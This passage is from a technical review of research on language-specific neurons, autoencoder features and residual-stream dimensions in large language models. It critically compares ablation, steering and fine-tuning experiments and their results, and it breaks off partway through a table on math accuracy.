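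They interpret this as a "fallback" order inside the model, but the intervention did more than switch neurons off. Setting the neurons to zero had too little effect, so they used −1, and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. If these are SiLU values, as the description of the method suggests, they are impossible in normal operation, since SiLU never goes below about −0.28. A neuron held at −1 pushes the output in the opposite direction from when it is active. The experiment therefore shows which languages appear when the intervention pushes the model away from English, not which language the model would use if its English neurons were merely silent.

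### Language confusion

Language confusion occurs when a model answers in a language the user did not ask for. The switch can affect a whole reply, one line or a single word. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) studied this in Llama 3 8B, using a benchmark that checks the language of every line of a response. Across 14 languages other than English, only 35.7% of lines were in the right language. A version of the model with multilingual instruction tuning reached about 98%.

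The first token in the wrong language, called the confusion point, strongly affects the text that follows. Nie and colleagues replaced that token with the one the multilingual version chose, then let the original model continue. The share of correct lines, with English included, rose from 39.9% to 73.3%, so one English word evidently makes further English more likely.

To find the neurons involved, they measured how much each one raised the log-probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

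$$\text{Imp}(v)=\ln p(w\mid h+v)-\ln p(w\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after the layer's attention block, and $v$ is the neuron's contribution to it. If adding $v$ raises the probability of an English word from 0.20 to 0.25, the neuron's importance is 0.22. The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. This is consistent with the predictions decoded from the intermediate layers, where English tokens dominated until late in the network. The target language overtook English in the last few layers when the reply was correct, but never did when the reply was confused.

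Nie and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons to set to zero.

| Neurons set to zero | Lines in the right language (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7 |
| Those most often among the top 300 | 35.8 |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1 |
| Those whose importance fell most after multilingual tuning | 77.8 |

The first selection made no difference, so the result depends on which 100 important neurons are disabled. The best selection had little effect on other tasks. Accuracy on XNLI fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and sentiment classification was almost unchanged.

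In the line-level results, the edit brought only Chinese, Portuguese, Spanish and Italian within ten percentage points of the model with multilingual tuning. Korean reached 40%, against 100% for the tuned model. These results do not support their claim that the edit matches multilingual tuning for most languages. The best selection also requires the tuned model, which already solves the problem, and Llama 3.1 8B is already close to perfect on the same benchmark. The method is therefore of limited use as a repair and more useful as evidence about where the language switch fails.

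Nie and colleagues chose these neurons for promoting the wrong word at particular moments, so the neurons are not language-specific in the sense of LAPE. Still, the results fit well with those of Tang and colleagues. If late neurons raise the scores of words in different languages, it should be possible to correct the output by strengthening the right language or weakening the wrong one.

### What steering shows about a neuron's role

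Even when a group of neurons can change the output language, it need not contain the model's knowledge of that language. Suppose we hold a set $S$ of feed-forward neurons in one layer at constant activations $c_j$. Their combined contribution to the residual stream is

$$\sum_{j\in S} c_j\,w_{\text{out},j},$$

which is the same vector at every token position. This vector can make German words more likely in general. But it is the same after "the dog" and after "the cat", so it carries no information about which German word should come next. The rest of the model has to supply that.

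The translation experiments fit this account. Steering had a much better effect on Llama 2's translations than on XGLM's, presumably because Llama 2 was already better at translating when given the target language. A set of neurons can make a model more likely to write in German without storing German vocabulary or grammar.

Steering also doesn't show how the model normally chooses a language. It might work through a mechanism that the model rarely uses, and a prompt that names the language usually outweighs it. Finally, Tang and colleagues and *Language Arithmetics* don't compare their results with steering random neurons. Steering random neurons would be unlikely to produce Indonesian in particular, but it might disrupt the model's preference for English, which would be enough to improve some replies.

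### Activating neurons during a task

Turning up a language's neurons might improve a model's answers in that language if the neurons hold knowledge that the model underuses. Mondal and colleagues tested this after training their models on English examples of each task, and found no setting that helped consistently. Setting the LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to their average values for the test language changed XNLI accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu. On XQuAD, changing the neurons identified by their percentile method raised exact match in Chinese from 56 to 61 but lowered it in Hindi from 38 to 34.

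*Language Arithmetics* reports better results on translation, question answering, reading comprehension and XNLI. Adding the target language's average activations usually helped, and activating a related language's neurons often did too, though most effects were modest or neutral. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the difference from Mondal's results to testing a wider range of languages, adding activations instead of replacing them, and using models that had not been trained on the tasks.

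The last of these probably matters most, at least on XNLI. Without task training, Mistral Nemo scored between 33% and 35% in every language, about chance for three options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% in Hindi and only 13% in Urdu. A score that far below chance suggests that many of its replies contained no valid option. Activating almost any language's neurons improved the Hindi and Urdu scores. Gurgurov and colleagues think this may be because single neurons serve several functions. A simpler explanation is that the intervention made the model more likely to answer in the required format. Models that have already learned the format, like those of Mondal and colleagues, could not gain in this way.

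### Training only the selected units

Training can add knowledge that steering can't supply. Zhao and colleagues trained only the units in the base version of Mistral 7B that PLND had selected for a language, using next-token prediction on 400 Wikipedia documents in that language. They averaged the results over tests of mathematical reasoning, reading, common-sense knowledge and summarisation.

| Language tested | Before training | Random units trained | Selected units trained |
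|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |

The English row averages the four models trained on the other languages. English improved by 3.5 points, more than any target language, without any English training text. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that languages have clearly separate units. It looks more like evidence against separation, since training units that served only Thai should leave English unchanged. PLND's lists can include units that matter for every language, and better use of those units could help with every test.

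The 400 documents also probably didn't teach the model much new Thai or Swahili, but they may have made existing knowledge easier to use. In a parallel experiment on five high-resource languages, 800 documents gave worse results than 400, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to overfitting to Wikipedia.

Mondal and colleagues trained neurons too, but on 100,000 English XNLI examples. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a small correction to it, and they masked the correction so that it affected only the selected neurons:

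$$W' = W + M\odot(BA)$$

$B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices with few parameters, and $M$ is 1 for weights that belong to selected neurons and 0 elsewhere. They also trained the attention layers and the final classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu was 0 to 0.4 points lower than without neuron training. It made no difference whether they trained English neurons, target-language neurons or both, and training random neurons gave about the same accuracy.

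Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, using the same detection method as Mondal and colleagues but the same kind of training text as Zhao and colleagues. They trained LAPE neurons on up to 100 million tokens of web text in each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. They updated all three weight vectors of each neuron, or 12,288 numbers per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Georgian had 1,150 neurons, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, and Welsh had 6,020, about 0.9%.

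The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B. The translation row is the mean of the study's four translation tests, and topic classification uses short texts in the target languages.

| Test | Before training | LAPE neurons | Random neurons | LoRA | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | 18.3 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 9.8 |
| Reading, Belebele (%) | 66.5 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 21.2 |
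| Topic classification (%) | 40.9 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| General tests in English (%) | 63.1 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 56.1 | 25.5 |

Training the LAPE neurons raised the average score across all target-language tests from 29.6 to 33.0, while training random neurons raised it only to 29.9. On translation, however, training random neurons produced about 92% of the improvement that training the LAPE neurons did. The advantage of training the LAPE neurons was that it did not damage reading, classification or English.

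This might happen because a change in a neuron's output vector affects the model only when the neuron is active, so retraining neurons that are mostly inactive on English should do little harm to English. However, the study calculated LAPE using only the 12 target languages, so it did not check that the neurons were inactive on English text. In the later layers, the output vectors also changed three to five times as much as the input weights, so the training seems to have altered what the neurons contribute more than when they activate.

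The random neurons were spread evenly over the layers, while the LAPE neurons were mostly in the upper ones. This difference could also explain the results, because training upper-layer neurons might be safer whatever language they respond to. Training random neurons from the same layers would test this. The whole-model results are also a weak comparison, because a Belebele score of 21% is below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the training settings were unsuitable.

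The gains varied widely between languages and models. Maltese improved by 21.5 points in Aya Expanse 8B, while Georgian fell by 1.1 in Llama 3.1 8B and Slovenian by 2.4 in Mistral Nemo. Languages with less data generally gained more. In Llama, more training text helped in five of the seven languages tested, so the limit that Zhao and colleagues hit at 400 documents does not apply generally.

### Why the training results disagree

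| Study | Training text | Parts trained | Change with selected units (points) | Change with random units (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 400 documents in the target language | PLND units in attention and feed-forward blocks | +1.7 to +2.9 | −0.5 to 0 |
| Mondal and colleagues | 100,000 English task examples | LAPE neurons, attention layers and classifier | −0.4 to 0 | About the same |
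| Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues | Up to 100 million tokens in the target language | LAPE neurons | +3.5 on average | +0.3 on average |

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Mondal and colleagues and Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues both used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Both groups also used LAPE, though with different languages and cut-offs. Attention units may have contributed to the gains Zhao and colleagues found, but they cannot be essential, because training LAPE neurons alone also produced gains.

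The training text is the most likely cause. Both studies that found improvements used text in the target language, while Mondal and colleagues used English. The way a neuron learns makes this plausible. At one token position, the gradient of the training loss $L$ with respect to the neuron's output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{out},j}} = a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{FFN}(x)}.$$

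If an Urdu neuron's activation $a_j$ is close to zero on English text, English examples provide little information about how to change its output vector, and they provide no new Urdu words. Mondal and colleagues tested whether skill at a task carries over from English through these neurons, which is a different question from whether Urdu text can improve the model's Urdu.

Other differences could add to the effect. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers, which may have learned the task well enough that training the neurons added little. Vietnamese and Hindi probably had less room to improve than Maltese or Welsh. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues add that training through LoRA is less direct than updating the neurons' own weights. None of the three studies changes only the training text. One way to do this would be to train the same Urdu neurons once on English XNLI examples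 and once on ordinary Urdu text, then run both models on the same tests.

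## Is the single neuron the right unit?

Neurons are convenient to study because the architecture already defines them, but training doesn't require each one to have a single function. If a model encodes "this is French" across many neurons that also have other functions, every list of French neurons will include some that aren't specific to French, however good the detection method. Researchers have therefore looked for language-specific information in other units, such as features learned by a second network, dimensions of the residual stream, attention heads and experts.

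### Three features in two neurons

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons, so that one neuron takes part in several features. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but must represent French, Spanish and program code. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{French}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{Spanish}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \text{code}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

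Later layers read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and ignoring negative results. On French text, the reading is 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two features, so only the French reading counts. If two features are present at once, as in a program with French comments, both of their readings are 0.5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as languages, since most text is in only one.

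The table shows how strongly each feature registers on its own text after an ablation.

| Neuron set to zero | French | Spanish | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Zeroing the first neuron erases French and weakens the other two features. Zeroing the second leaves French intact, but Spanish text and code then produce the same activations, (−0.5, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them. An ablation study would identify the first as a French neuron with side effects and the second as a neuron shared by Spanish and code, although the layer kept all three features distinct before the ablation.

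Real neurons can combine functions in a similar way. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a neuron in layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B that is strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Setting the neuron to zero would remove both responses.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. It computes feature activations $f$ from a residual-stream vector $x$, then reconstructs the vector from them:

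$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the example above, an autoencoder with three features could in principle recover all three directions from the two neurons.

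Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied existing autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama autoencoders have 32,768 features per layer, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Using 100 translated sentences in each of ten languages, they scored each feature $s$ for each language $L$ by a difference in average activation:

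$$\nu_s^L=\text{mean of } f_s \text{ in } L\;-\;\text{average of its means in the other languages}$$

For most languages, one feature in a layer scored far above the rest. Because the score is a difference, features with large values tend to score higher. A feature that averages 50 on French and 20 on other languages scores 30, while one that averages 25 on French and 0 on other languages scores 25, even though it is more specific to French.

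A small test, with only five sentences per language, suggests that these features respond to context as well as vocabulary. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences ending in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. A French noun at the end of an otherwise Spanish sentence activated the Spanish feature more, and the French feature less, than the same noun did on its own. The effect was stronger in deeper layers, and weaker for Korean nouns than for French ones.

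To ablate a feature, they removed the part of the residual stream that lies along its direction $\hat d$, a vector of length 1:

$$x' = x-\hat d\,(\hat d\cdot x)$$

Removing a language's top two features raised the loss on that language much more than on the others, by amounts that varied widely between layers. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. Deng and colleagues call this synergy, but redundancy would produce the same result, because removing just one feature will do little if either is enough to mark a text as French.

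The separation was not complete. In six of the layers between 7 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, and ablating French features noticeably hurt Spanish in some layers. Ablating features this way can also cause side effects, because it changes every token, even those where the feature is inactive. In the two-neuron example, removing the Spanish direction from French text lowers the French reading from 1 to 0.75, although no Spanish is present. Directions in a real model are usually much closer to perpendicular, but those for related languages may not be. The study also compares the damage across languages but has no control that removes random directions.

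The clearest numbers come from a steering test in which the model had to continue a text in a different language. The standard method adds a steering vector, the difference between average activations in two languages, at every token. The improved version adds it only at tokens where the source language's top two features are active. The table shows results averaged over the nine languages tested.

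| Model | Success, every token (%) | Success, selected tokens (%) | Loss on other languages, every token | Loss on other languages, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9 | 88.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 89.7 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The improved version also steered three layers, while the standard method steered only one because it got worse with more. In this test, the features only determine where to steer, and the steering vector changes the language. The results are therefore better evidence that the features recognise a language than that they produce it.

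### Steering the features themselves

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) edit the features directly with Neural FOXP2, a method that aims to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B. They train an autoencoder for each layer and run prompts with the same meaning in English, Hindi and Spanish. They select a feature only if it is more active in the target language than in English and, as a causal test, slightly increasing its activation makes target-language tokens more likely.

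They then find the directions along which the selected features change most consistently between English and the target language. While the model runs, they push the features along these directions and subtract a component associated with English. They do this in consecutive layers, chosen because the directions there are strong and reproducible.

The main measure is the total probability of target-language tokens minus that of English tokens at the start of a reply. Before any intervention, it was −0.55 for Hindi and −0.52 for Spanish. The table shows how much each intervention changed it. "Leakage" is the shift towards Spanish when the target is Hindi.

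| Intervention | Hindi | Spanish | Leakage | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for the language | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Equally many random features | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Layers outside the chosen block | +0.21 | +0.19 | +0.12 | −0.02 |
| Selected features, without the common directions | +0.54 | +0.52 | +0.09 | −0.02 |
| Common directions, without selecting features | +0.48 | +0.46 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
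| Full method | +0.85 | +0.82 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

These controls are better than those in most neuron-steering studies. Editing random features had little effect, so this kind of edit is not enough on its own to switch languages. Limiting the edit to selected features also reduced leakage from 0.18 to 0.03.

There are reasons to be cautious about Saha and colleagues' results, however. They describe some outcomes as "expected" rather than observed. Their main comparison has no results for the LAPE-style neuron baseline they mention or for a planned test that masks the selected features. The prompt baseline is also surprisingly weak. English tokens remained more probable even when the prompt asked for Hindi, whereas in Kojima and colleagues' translation test, naming the language was nearly always enough for Llama 2. The tasks and measures differ, but a poor prompt would make steering look better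 than it is.

Hindi and Spanish are also an easy pair for testing leakage, because they use different scripts and are only distantly related. Spanish and Portuguese would be harder to separate. The paper claims improved performance on translation, question answering and other tasks, but the full method lowered the task score by 0.01. This is evidence that the method can change the output language with little loss of quality, but not that it improves the model's Hindi.

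### A few dimensions of the residual stream

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) works directly with the individual numbers that make up the residual stream, without an autoencoder. The models tested have 4,096 or 5,120 of these dimensions per token. One version of the method averages the final-layer vectors over 50 English sentences and separately over their translations, then selects the 400 dimensions where the two averages differ most. Another version uses only target-language text and selects the dimensions that change most between a middle layer and the final one.

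The method steers the model by overwriting the selected dimensions in one layer with their average final-layer values in the target language, multiplied by a constant. The table compares it with neuron steering on Kojima and colleagues' test, which asks for a translation without naming the target language. The results are averages over five target languages, and the BLEU scores cover only outputs in the right language.

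| Model | Units steered | In the target language (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons, Kojima's method | 60.8 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons, Tang's method | 72.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 400 dimensions | 92.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons, Kojima's method | 47.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons, Tang's method | 63.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 400 dimensions | 96.3 | 18.1 |

The dimensions switch the language more reliably, but Tang's neurons give better translations when the switch succeeds. On the paper's combined score, accuracy times BLEU, the dimensions lead by only 16.6 to 15.8 in the smaller model and by 17.4 to 14.2 in the larger one. The researchers tuned the layer and strength of their own method on this task but ran the neuron methods with their original settings. On a question-answering test, the neurons did slightly better in the smaller model and the dimensions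 did better in the larger one.

Most of the effect may come from far fewer than 400 dimensions. In one setting for Llama 2 7B, 50 dimensions reached a combined score of 13.6, compared with 15.8 for 400. But different languages share many of the selected dimensions. Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400, and French and Spanish share 152. Even French and Japanese, the pair with the smallest overlap, share 88, more than twice the 39 expected from two random selections.

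One explanation is that the method picks some dimensions with large values in every language. It ranks dimensions by raw differences, without allowing for how much each one normally varies, and the version that uses only target-language text doesn't compare languages at all. Saha and colleagues warn that a few outlier dimensions can disproportionately influence a transformer. Overwriting 400 random dimensions, and then 400 with values as large as those of the selected dimensions, would help show how much of the steering effect is specific to language.

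There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that single dimensions of the residual stream are natural units. We could rotate the whole stream, making each new dimension a mixture of the old ones, and the model would give the same output if we adjusted the matrices that read from and write to the stream. Neurons can't be mixed this way because the SiLU function acts on each one separately. Training might still concentrate language in a few dimensions, but the architecture does not particularly favor this.

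### Attention heads and experts

Attention heads and experts are larger units defined by the model's architecture. An attention block has several heads, and each computes separately how much information to draw from each earlier position. A head might, for example, carry information about the prompt's language to the position where the model writes its reply. To test this, researchers could ablate the head and check whether the model still answers correctly but in the wrong language.

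A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with a set of smaller blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that this makes such models sparse by design. The share of a language's tokens sent to an expert resembles a neuron's firing rate, so a score like LAPE would work for experts too.

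Experts in a mixture-of-experts model are easy to count and switch off, but that doesn't make their contents specific to a language. An expert contains many neurons, and French text may use different ones from English text within the same expert. The router could also separate tokens by script or subject rather than by language. Blocking a "French" expert would therefore need the same safeguards as ablating neurons, including a comparison with blocking another expert that the model uses equally often. Attention heads have a similar limitation, since each head outputs a vector that can carry many features at once.

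### Neurons without an autoencoder

The case for returning to neurons comes from circuit tracing, which looks for a small set of units that account for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Neuron circuits had looked much larger in earlier work, partly because researchers used the dimensions of the feed-forward block's output instead of the neurons inside it. Switching to the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of tracing contributions closed the remaining gap with the autoencoder circuits.

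That test concerned English grammar, so it doesn't show that neurons separate languages well. In a second experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the model had to give the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons counted as language-specific, meaning that their contribution to the answer was almost always higher, or almost always lower, for prompts in one language than for prompts in the others.

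The test for a language-specific neuron is easier to pass than it sounds, because each language has only six prompts and their wording is almost identical. A neuron that responds to the French word for "opposite" would count as a French neuron. The automatic description of one of the highest-ranked English neurons refers to the word "Answer", which was part of the prompt template.

None of the language-specific neurons controlled the output language by itself, but the paper reports a single neuron with a large effect on another task. Changing that neuron's strength made the model name a state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions. Because the method can detect such neurons, finding none for language is stronger evidence that none exist, although 54 prompts are too few to rule them out.

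Hundreds of neurons with small effects and one or two dominant autoencoder features may reflect the same mechanism. If the output vectors of many French neurons point partly in the same direction, an autoencoder trained on the residual stream could represent their combined output as one French feature. Removing that feature would then cancel the effects of many neurons at once. Comparing the neurons' output vectors with the feature's direction would test this.

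### Does the early-and-late pattern survive?

| Unit | Models | Where researchers found it or steered it best |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, by contribution | Llama 3.1 8B | All depths, with a large peak in the final layers |
| Autoencoder features | Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | All depths examined |
| Autoencoder features, Neural FOXP2 | Llama 3 8B | Early to middle layers, the only range allowed |
| Residual-stream dimensions | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Aya-23 | Layer 19 in both Llama 2 models, layers 21 to 29 in the others |

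Language-specific neurons are still concentrated in the late layers when researchers measure neurons by their contribution instead of their activity. The early peak does not clearly reappear, but there was hardly one among the LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 8B either. Attention units fit the original pattern better, since Zhao and colleagues found fewer language-specific ones in the middle layers of Mistral 7B.

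Units in the residual stream can't show which layers produce a language signal. The stream is a running sum, so a French signal written in layer 2 can still be present in layer 20. Finding a French feature in every layer shows only that the information is available there. The best layer for steering doesn't identify the layers that produce the signal either, because a steering signal has to arrive before the layers that act on it. Steering in layer 19 is therefore compatible with language-specific neurons near the end of the model. Neural FOXP2 is weak evidence for an earlier location, because Saha and colleagues decided in advance to search only the early and middle layers.

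### Cleaner, or only sparser?

Autoencoder features look cleaner than neurons partly because of how autoencoders compute them. Suppose a unit has a value of 0.6 on French text and 0.1 on English text. If an autoencoder subtracts 0.2 and sets negative results to zero, the values become 0.4 and 0. The unit now appears to respond only to French, although this step has added no information about the language. Training for sparsity encourages such cut-offs.

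Autoencoders can also divide one concept into several narrower features, so a larger set of features may contain units that look even purer. They reconstruct the activations imperfectly, and what they leave out could include information about language. Selective activity alone therefore does not show that autoencoders have found better units.

A fair comparison would use interventions in the same model. Researchers could ablate just enough neurons, features or dimensions to raise the NLL of French by one nat, then see which ablation damaged Spanish and English least. None of the studies above does this. Neural FOXP2 has the strongest evidence of selective control, but it reports no neuron result for comparison. Intervening on residual-stream dimensions switches languages more often than intervening on neurons does, but the dimensions for different languages overlap heavily.

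Alternatives to single neurons currently look more useful for controlling the output language than for dividing a model into separate languages. Superposition is a good reason to distrust the label on any single neuron, but it probably doesn't explain all the overlap between languages. French and Spanish share neurons, autoencoder features and residual-stream dimensions, which suggests that the model processes the two languages partly in the same way.

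## How do language-specific parts work with shared middle layers?

A model can process French and Spanish text with many of the same units and still produce output in the right language. The usual explanation is that early layers convert text from any language into a shared representation of its meaning, middle layers work on that meaning, and late layers convert the result into words of the required language.

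Tang et al. and Zhao et al. each proposed a version of this account. Zhao et al. decoded the internal state of two models into tokens at every layer while the models processed non-English queries. The tokens were mainly non-English in the first and last layers and mainly English in the middle. Zhao et al. hypothesised that the middle layers use attention to reason in English and feed-forward blocks to draw on factual knowledge in many languages.

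This combines two claims that need separate tests. Languages could share the middle layers without the shared representation being English.

### Meaning and language in one vector

Suppose a model has to complete *Le contraire de « petit » est* ("The opposite of 'small' is"). In the simplest version of the account, the residual-stream vector is a sum of two parts:

$$x = z_{\text{meaning}} + z_{\text{language}}$$

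In a simple example, four perpendicular directions of length 1 represent "small", "large", French and English. After the early layers, the vector for this prompt has a value of 3 along "small", 3 along French and 0 along the other two.

A middle neuron then turns "small" into "large". Its gate weights point along "small", and so do its other input weights, which are a third as long. The gate product is 3, which gives a SiLU value of 2.86, and the other product is 1, so the activation is 2.86. If the output vector is "large" minus "small", the stream now has 2.86 along "large", 0.14 along "small" and still 3 along French. The neuron's input weights have no component along French or English, so the English prompt would produce exactly the same activation. (A real neuron would also need a signal that the prompt asks for an opposite.)

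A late neuron promotes the token *grand*. Its gate weights point along French and its other input weights along "large".

| State of the residual stream | SiLU of the gate product | Other product | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, "large" | 2.86 | 2.86 | 8.2 |
| English, "large" | 0 | 2.86 | 0 |
| French, "small" | 2.86 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron promotes *grand* only when both conditions hold, because a product is zero if either factor is zero. Switching it off would prevent the model from producing a French word, while switching off the middle neuron would affect the antonym in every language.

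The example also shows a weakness of LAPE, which measures only the gate. The late neuron's gate is open on all French text, so LAPE would classify it as a French neuron, although it contributes nothing unless the meaning is "large". If the two sets of input weights were swapped, the neuron would do the same job with almost the same activation, 8.1. But its gate would open for "large" in every language, so LAPE would not classify it as a French neuron.

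### Language directions

In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) looked for such directions in XLM-R, an encoder trained on 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they calculated the mean of its vectors and the directions in which they vary most. They needed 335 of the model's 768 dimensions for a typical language.

They then removed everything outside a language's own directions, and perplexity barely rose. It rose a lot when they used another language's mean and directions instead, but only moderately in the middle layers when they kept the original mean and changed only the directions. Languages therefore vary in similar ways around different means. In layers 6 to 11 of 12, the average difference between two languages' directions was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

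This suggests a simple way to change language $A$ into language $B$, which is to add the difference between the two means:

$$h' = h + (\mu_B - \mu_A)$$

Chang and colleagues combined this shift with a projection onto the directions of language $B$. The share of predicted tokens in the vocabulary of $B$ rose from 10% to 47%, and the share for $A$ fell from 75% to 21%. The initial 10% comes from tokens that both languages use. The means evidently carry a lot of information about language, though more than half the predictions were still outside the target vocabulary.

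This study offers much less evidence about the meaning part of the sum. Chang and colleagues tested language-neutral directions that encode a token's position in the text and its part of speech. Position enters XLM-R in the same form for every language, so its neutrality is unsurprising. Part of speech is a better test because the model has to learn it, and nouns, verbs and adjectives did form separate clusters regardless of language. Chang and colleagues only conjecture that middle layers process meaning along neutral directions. They also point out that small sets of directions in a high-dimensional space are likely to be perpendicular anyway.

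Middle layers can be shared and still carry information about which language the text is in. Between layers 5 and 9, the vectors hardly changed along the directions that separate languages, much as the French component in the example passes the middle neuron unchanged.

Tang and colleagues measured how similar Llama 2 70B's representations of translated texts are at each layer. The similarity rises quickly, peaks and then gradually falls, while the number of language-specific neurons follows roughly the reverse pattern. They infer that the early language-specific neurons map languages into a shared space and that the late ones map meaning back to vocabulary. This is a correlation across the layers of one model, and it covers only texts that are translations of each other. Representations of all texts might become more alike in the middle layers, even when the texts don't share meaning, so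 unrelated texts would be a useful control. The explanation of the early neurons also can't hold for all models, since some, such as Llama 3.1 8B, have few language-specific neurons in their early layers. If these models convert their input into a shared form, other parts must do most of the conversion.

### Switching off one stage at a time

Zhao and colleagues tested the account more directly. They divided the layers of Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B into early, middle and late groups and switched off the units that PLND selected in particular groups. The table shows the change in score for English and the average change for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The reading test is XQuAD. Summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, and the other tasks by percentage of correct answers.

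| Units switched off | Test | Vicuna: English | Vicuna: others | Mistral: English | Mistral: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Reading | −0.5 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.4 |
| Middle | Reading | −15.9 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.7 |
| Late | Reading | −0.4 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Middle | Mathematics | −13.2 | −9.8 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Early and late | Mathematics | −2.3 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −8.2 |
| Middle, attention only | Common sense | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.1 | −8.6 |
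| Middle, feed-forward only | Common sense | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| Late | Summaries | 0.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

(The English reading scores for Vicuna imply slightly different starting points, so those changes could be off by up to 0.8 points.)

The results for the early layers match the account's prediction. Removing the selected units from these layers lowered reading scores by seven to eight points in the other languages and by less than one point in English. However, Zhao and colleagues chose the boundaries between the groups using the Chinese part of the same reading test, which may have made this contrast sharper.

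Switching off the supposedly language-specific units in Vicuna's middle layers hurt English about as much as the other languages, so these units are not really language-specific. This supports the idea of a shared middle, but in Mistral, switching off the middle units lowered reading-test scores by more than twice as many points in the other languages as in English. The drops in mathematics were about equal, but switching off random middle units lowered scores by 6.8 points in English and only 2.3 in the other languages. Beyond that baseline, English lost 1.0 point and the others lost 5.6. Mistral's middle layers therefore seem to contain units that matter mainly for languages other than English.

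The proposed division between attention for reasoning and feed-forward blocks for knowledge is less well supported. Scores on the common-sense test, which is supposed to measure knowledge, fell by 8.6 to 24.1 points without the selected attention units but by at most 2.4 points without the feed-forward ones. The feed-forward units affected other languages more than English, but the effect was small.

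The evidence for the last stage is also weak. Switching off the late units lowered summary scores by only 1.1 to 1.5 points in languages other than English, whereas switching off selected units throughout the network reduced them almost to zero. Other late units may compensate, or most of the larger drop may have come from damage to earlier layers. The language-confusion experiments by Nie and colleagues provide better support for a late conversion into words. Disabling 100 neurons, chosen from a pool concentrated in the final layers, corrected the output language in many replies.

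### Mathematics without Spanish or Chinese neurons

If reasoning takes place in shared layers, a model should be able to solve math problems without the neurons for a particular language. Armstrong and colleagues tested this on 150 math word problems. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from zeroing a language's neurons compared with zeroing the same number of random neurons.

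| Neurons set to zero | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
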